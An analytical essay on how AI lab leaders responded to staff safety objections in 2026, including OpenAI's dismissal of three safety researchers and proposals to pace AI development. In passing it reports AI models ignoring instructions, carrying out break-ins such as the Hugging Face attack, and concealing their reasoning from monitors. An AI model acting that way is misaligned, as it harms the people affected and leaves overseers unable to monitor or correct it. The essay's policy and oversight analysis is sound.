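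Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every lab, that democratic countries agree on safety standards, and that governments eventually coordinate with authoritarian states. The next day, he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

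In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) compares what Coxon and Amodei wanted. Coxon thought the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and that no private company should decide alone to start building self-improving superintelligence. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In paddo's reading, Amodei agreed about the danger but rejected the remedy and left Anthropic in charge of its own speed. paddo concludes that the agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

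That is a little too harsh, because a lab gives up some secrecy and control when it lets outsiders watch from inside. But Amodei did accept Coxon's premises more readily than his demand. Coxon may not have changed Amodei's mind about the premises either, since Amodei wrote that he had become convinced of the need for more caution "over the last few months". The resignation probably affected the timing of the essay more than its content.

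Coxon repeated his warning to New York City Council on 5 October. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that he thought it "more likely than not" that people would lose control of AI. He compared the labs to start-ups that move fast and fix things later, an approach he thought acceptable for a photo-sharing app but not for AI. Anthropic's representative, Logan Graham, replied that the company welcomed "smart regulation" and that "getting this wrong has real consequences".

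Coxon also told the council that AI now writes most of the labs' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully. This claim is more useful than his forecast of extinction because an auditor could test it by choosing a few hundred recent changes at random and counting how many a person had properly reviewed. A leader could also act on it without slowing the whole industry, so Anthropic's response to this claim would be better evidence of its leaders' receptivity than its response to the forecast.

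### The cancelled release

In late September OpenAI cancelled Astra 6.1, which it considered unreliable and too likely to ignore instructions. It instead launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model. The Straits Times reports that Sol would cost a fifth as much as Astra.

OpenAI's cancellation was a real change of plan, and it came in the same month as Amodei's essay and Coxon's resignation. But no report names an employee who asked for it. It may have been prompted by an internal objection, as successful ones rarely become public, or it may have been ordinary quality control. A model that ignores customers' instructions is both a poor product and a possible danger, so we can't tell from the decision which problem mattered more to Altman.

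### What leaders agreed to and what it cost them

By mid-September Amodei, Altman and Musk had all said publicly that AI development needed to slow down, which many employees also wanted. This is hard to explain if power simply makes leaders stop listening to their staff, particularly in Musk's case.

An alternative explanation is that leaders find it easier to endorse a request to a government than an objection to their own decisions. The table compares what staff asked for with what they got.

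| What staff wanted | Who would have to act | What it would cost the lab | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for pacing AI research (*Pacing the Frontier*) | The US government | Nothing at first | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| A temporary ban on improving models, if needed (Coxon) | Governments or all the labs | A great deal | Amodei shared the concern but opposed a halt |
| Limits on a Pentagon contract (Turner) | Google | Possibly the contract | Google signed before finishing its review |
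| No advertising in ChatGPT (Hitzig) | OpenAI | A new source of income | OpenAI went ahead |
| No adult mode for ChatGPT (Beiermeister) | OpenAI | Some revenue | Unclear |

The pattern fits the alternative, but there are very few cases. Beiermeister's outcome is unclear, and of the other four requests, only the petition to the government succeeded. Even if it made no difference who had to act, there would be a one-in-four chance that the successful request was that petition. Coxon's case also suggests that how much a lab would have to give up matters more than who has to act. A ban would probably have needed governments too, and Amodei still didn't support it.

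Endorsing a petition could cost a lab far less than stopping alone, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a three-month delay would cost a lab $4 billion if it stopped alone, because customers would move to its rivals, but $1 billion if every lab had to stop. If endorsing a petition raises the chance of a compulsory delay by two percentage points, the endorsement's expected cost is 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million, which is 1/200 of the cost of stopping alone.

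The endorsements could still be sincere. A leader who believes that AI is moving too fast, but that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful, should want a rule that binds everyone. The petition's signatories make the same argument about competition. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that on 9 September OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. If Congress passed them, they could cost OpenAI a lot, but its American rivals would have to pay too.

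Asking for regulation carries some political risk. Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" shortly before Anthropic went public (Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*). Investors seem to have minded less. Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November, the day Amodei shared another essay calling for federal rules (Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*). The essay may not have contributed to the rise, but it evidently didn't deter investors.

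The labs also slowed or stopped some of their own work. According to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their evaluations after the summer's incidents while they added safeguards. OpenAI slowed one model in August and cancelled another in September. These actions are evidence that leaders did more than talk, but the known reasons for them are accidents, company rules and a faulty product. Nobody outside the labs can say how much staff objections contributed.

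Outside evaluation is a better test because its cost is modest and a lab can allow it without waiting for anyone else. Amodei proposed it for the whole industry in his essay. OpenAI promised to place outside safety auditors within the company, which would give them a view much closer to an employee's than an ordinary reviewer gets. But when the independent organisations METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave them data on only one week of it and limited their access in other ways, according to a New York Times report that Blumenthal cites.

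Anthropic had a similar dispute with a member of Congress. Representative Casar's office (2026) complained on 2 September that the company had not released the logs of break-ins by its own models or fully answered most of Casar's questions. Such logs might help hackers, which may be a good reason for a lab to keep them from the public but is a weaker reason to keep them from auditors whom the lab has chosen and bound to secrecy.

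For a time the labs also seemed to tolerate open disagreement. Hubinger and Marks were still at Anthropic several days after they supported Coxon, and several OpenAI researchers posted similar warnings. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" that it allowed him to say so, and OpenAI fired him within three weeks.

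## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October–December 2026

OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang along with Korbak, and The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. All three had worked on safety and spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. Balesni wrote on X on 10 September that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The Straits Times reports that Wang responded to Coxon's resignation by writing that the danger of speeding towards AI that improves itself was "hard to overstate".

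Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently, and had also looked into why the Astra models were harder to monitor than earlier ones. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

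Safety researchers know a lot of secrets, often talk to outsiders and see more to object to than most of their colleagues do. We should therefore expect many of them both among employees who break confidentiality rules and among those an intolerant company would want to remove.

### OpenAI's account

In its first statement, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that three people "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. After the researchers published a letter on 8 October, OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. In the public statement, it said they had violated "clear" policies, denied firing them for raising safety concerns and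 said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

OpenAI did not publicly identify the information or the person who received it, but The Wall Street Journal reported some details, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises. The investigation reportedly began after a September news article described a design that improved Astra's performance but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages.

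Bloomberg, by contrast, reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Either kind could be valuable to a competitor or a foreign government.

OpenAI had good reason to worry about spies. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. Leopold Aschenbrenner had also warned in 2023 that the company's security was far too weak, and a company that acted on his warning would probably become stricter with everyone, including its safety researchers. OpenAI may also have stayed silent simply to avoid disclosing the leaked information again.

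The disappearing messages are harder to interpret. They destroy evidence an investigator would need, so a company might treat them as a breach of trust without learning what was in them. But people also use them to protect sensitive conversations from hackers, and Sutskever used disappearing email in 2023 to send the directors his memo about Altman. Greenblatt then worked for Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate the Hugging Face incident, so talking to him was not suspicious in itself. It matters much more whether they discussed model designs and whether anyone had approved that.

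### The researchers' answers

The researchers addressed their letter to the board's safety committee and two other groups responsible for safety at OpenAI. They answered the allegations one by one, and each also posted a short account on X.

| | Reason for the dismissal, as the researcher describes it | Answer | Records that would test the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation | His messages to METR and the rules in force on each date |
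| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He coordinated with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | The documents he shared and the accounts of those directors and executives |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal and reported an accidental click within minutes | Her requests to the IT department, the access logs and her message to the executive |

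Korbak says OpenAI gave him the reason for his dismissal only verbally. By his account, the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. When Fortune asked, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. But AFP reported on 1 October, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

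The three also deny being the source of the article about Astra. Korbak and colleagues write that they had no reason to leak the story, because it undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits to models that nobody can monitor. That is a reasonable argument about motive, though someone in their position might have hoped that publicity would put pressure on the company. The argument also doesn't address OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals, because an investigation that fails to find the source of one leak may still uncover other breaches.

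Korbak's defence and OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear could both be right. A company can have clear general rules about sensitive information but no settled rules for a kind of investigation it has never run before. If that was the case at OpenAI, the dispute is about which rules applied when Korbak wrote to METR, and dated copies of the general rules and any rules for the investigation would do much to settle it.

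Wang's case should be the easiest to check, because it depends on computer records rather than on a judgment about how sensitive a conversation was. If the records match her account, firing her over the email alone would have been extremely harsh, and we would have good reason to suspect another motive. OpenAI may have found something else, but if so, it hasn't told her what, so she can't respond.

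### Whether open disagreement had been normal

The researchers wrote, "We could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and said this was "an integral part of working at OpenAI" until the week of the dismissals. They also wrote that the company had encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations.

This is good evidence against long-standing suppression, because people who believe their employer fired them unfairly have little reason to flatter it. But they wanted the directors to preserve an open culture, which gave them one reason to do so, since it is easier to ask a company to keep a tradition than to start one.

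Other former employees describe OpenAI differently. In August 2024, a few months after he resigned, Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at the company and estimated that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months, according to Fortune (2024). Aschenbrenner says he received an official warning for taking a security concern to the board. Wang was also more critical in her own post on X than in the letter, writing that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances".

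These accounts may describe different periods. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025, a year after it stopped threatening to take shares from departing staff who wouldn't sign its exit agreements. The company may have become more tolerant after that scandal, then less so when the Hugging Face incident drew regulators' attention. Alternatively, it may have tolerated opinions throughout but punished people who took information outside the chain of command. That would fit both Korbak's freedom to criticise OpenAI on X and the warning Aschenbrenner says he received.

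Hundreds of OpenAI employees, including the chief scientist, signed the petition expressing worry about the pace of AI. This is rough evidence that outspokenness alone doesn't explain why the company fired these three researchers.

It could still plausibly be a coincidence that all three researchers were outspoken. How likely that is depends almost entirely on whom OpenAI investigated, which invented percentages can illustrate. If one OpenAI employee in ten is publicly outspoken about safety, three people picked at random would all be outspoken only one time in 1,000. But OpenAI was apparently investigating people who spoke to outside safety groups. If 70% of those people are outspoken, three picked at random from that group would all be outspoken 34% of the time.

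### What would settle the dispute

A careful search of almost anyone's messages will eventually turn up a broken rule, so the most useful document would be a list of everyone whose phone or email OpenAI examined, with the reason for each search. If the security team questioned everyone who knew about Astra's design, it was probably looking for a leak. But if it questioned only people who had campaigned for monitorability, the campaign was probably part of the reason, even if every breach it found was real.

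Knowing how OpenAI treated other employees would be nearly as informative. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, it also fired Pavel Izmailov, who had spent some time on the safety team. All five people in these two episodes had worked on safety. But reporters are much more interested in a fired safety researcher than in a salesperson fired for leaking, so we can't infer that OpenAI punishes only safety staff. Its personnel files would show what happened to people who used disappearing messages for other purposes.

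To support any claim about the effect of power on Altman, outsiders would also need to know who decided on the dismissals. The head of safety told Korbak that the company no longer trusted him, but that doesn't establish whether Altman ordered the dismissals, approved them or learned of them afterwards.

The Signal messages may have disappeared from every phone. If so, only the people in the chats know what they contained, and all of them have a stake in the answer. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. An independent reviewer could interview them and Greenblatt separately and compare their accounts with the internal records, but this would be weaker evidence than the messages themselves.

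A court case might not settle the question of motive either, because the dismissals may be legal whatever the motive was. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, knew of no law protecting the kind of disclosures to private outsiders that OpenAI alleged, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that a lawful dismissal isn't necessarily right, and that he was withholding judgment until more facts came out.

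Regulators may have better access to the documents. In the same week as the dismissals, California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoena concerns cybersecurity incidents and risks, so it could cover some of the correspondence with METR. Investigators would have to widen their investigation to examine why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers.

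### How a dismissal deters colleagues

OpenAI's remaining employees don't know the company's motive any better than outsiders do, and they have to decide what is safe to do. Forlini reports that the argument over the dismissals continued both inside the company and on social media. Korbak and colleagues wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Wang warned staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

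Suppose a researcher who would lose $2 million in shares if fired wants to send METR a technical explanation that nobody has explicitly approved. If the researcher puts the chance of being fired for it at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $2,000. If news of a colleague's dismissal raises that estimate to 1 in 100, the expected loss rises to $20,000. The amounts are invented, but the calculation is the same whether OpenAI fired the colleague for a serious leak or for being a nuisance. Only a credible explanation of what the colleague did wrong could lower the estimate again.

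This deterrent benefits OpenAI if it stops real leaks. But staff who don't know which conversations are allowed will also avoid some that the company would have permitted. Those whose work requires them to talk to outsiders will lose the most such conversations.

It also affects some objections much more than others. Broad forecasts that nobody can check remain fairly safe. Anyone can post on X what they think the probability of human extinction is without revealing a secret, and OpenAI let its staff do so. But an employee who wants to convince an outside expert that a monitoring system doesn't work may have to explain how the model works. After October, staff therefore have most reason to keep quiet about the objections that experts can check.

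Outside auditors' work would also become harder. METR and Redwood had only six days of access during the Hugging Face investigation. An evaluator with so little time depends heavily on a helpful contact inside the company, and the next person in Korbak's job will know what happened to him and may be less willing to help.

OpenAI's directors can tell better than outsiders whether the dismissals frightened staff. They see the reports staff make through the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires, and could compare the number made in the months before and after October. A sharp fall would suggest fear, but a rise would be harder to interpret, because staff who no longer dared to raise concerns openly might have switched to the anonymous channel.

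The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would take little effort and wouldn't require the company to admit any mistake. It would also help OpenAI enforce its own rules, since an employee who broke a clear written policy would have little ground for complaint. The researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to auditors, which would demand more of the company. On 12 September Altman had committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and the researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to back out.

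### The letter from Congress and an earlier warning

Representative Greg Casar called the dismissals "outrageous" as soon as they became public, and wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. At that point, nobody outside the company knew what the researchers had shared. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, sent Altman a longer letter with 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

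The members of Congress asked in their letter what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies, and they wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Full answers would fill many of the gaps in the public record, but a letter from individual members doesn't have the force of a subpoena. A promise that covered all safety information would also be hard for any lab to keep, because a description of how a model's safeguards work is useful to someone trying to defeat them.

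The lawmakers also raised a case that may reveal more about OpenAI's leaders than the dismissals do. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI's August reply to Casar had not mentioned these warnings.

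If the report is accurate, executives heard a specific objection from their own staff, had time to act on it and rejected it. The objection looks sound in hindsight. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the Hugging Face break-in, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That would have given someone plenty of time to stop the test. But the replay doesn't prove that earlier monitoring would have prevented the attack, because engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what it has to catch.

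The executives' reported answer points towards commercial pressure, because they cited the schedule and didn't claim that the employees were wrong. A boss made overconfident by power might have said the same thing, but competition alone explains it. The report doesn't establish whether the warning reached Altman. Its account passed from employees to a newspaper to a group of politicians, and nobody has published the original messages.

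By late October, according to the lawmakers, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The lawmakers wanted the pause to continue until independent oversight was in place. The pause probably cost much more than the monitoring that executives had reportedly refused as too slow when only employees were asking for it. It shows that OpenAI's leaders could act on safety at considerable expense once the danger had become public.

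### Outspoken staff at other labs

Anthropic seems to have treated its critics more gently that autumn, but it faced an easier test. Coxon had already resigned when he accused it of gambling with people's lives, so the company could not fire him. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks supported him without immediately losing their jobs, but they had posted opinions, as Korbak had done without trouble at first. Nobody had accused them of passing on technical secrets. Anthropic said in September that it would let METR and other outside evaluators verify its safety practices, so its staff will soon have more of the contact with outsiders that led to the dispute at OpenAI.

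Alex Turner published his criticism of the Pentagon contract after he had left Google DeepMind. Google's head of AI safety and Meta's chief scientist signed the petition in July, but they were senior and two competing labs welcomed it, so signing took less courage than a junior employee would need to criticise a product. The xAI co-founders who left in February didn't publicly object to anything.

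None of these cases involved a safety researcher whom the company suspected of leaking its designs, so we can't infer from them whether another lab would have acted differently in OpenAI's place. A fair comparison would require knowing how each company handles suspected leaks in general. Researchers can be fired for mishandling conversations with METR only if their lab allows those conversations, so OpenAI may also have had more disputes of this kind that year simply because it had let outside investigators in after a serious accident.

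### Altman and Brockman's proposal

In Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026), one campaigner noted that Altman had called for AI development to slow down, then said, "Yet he is allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe." The contrast grew sharper on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

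This proposal comes close to what the dismissed researchers had wanted. By their account, Wang had coined the term "pacing", and Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree to common commitments. The similarity gives some support to OpenAI's claim that it didn't fire them for their views, because a company has little reason to punish an opinion its chief executive is about to adopt. But a leader can agree with critics and still resent them, particularly if they have been making their case to outsiders. The proposal may also have been partly a response to the criticism that followed the dismissals.

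Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is typically as unsure of the next word as someone choosing blindly among eight equally likely words. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and every lab already uses something like it in training.

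Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Such training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its text prediction, so a lab could stay within the limit while its systems grew more dangerous.

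A limit on perplexity also doesn't address the researchers' main complaint that OpenAI's models were becoming harder to monitor. Two models can predict text equally well even if one writes out its reasoning and the other conceals it. The proposal would help only if the safeguards a lab has to demonstrate include the ability to monitor its models. It also depends on other companies agreeing, whereas OpenAI could give auditors the access Altman promised, and write down the rules for talking to them, without waiting for anyone.
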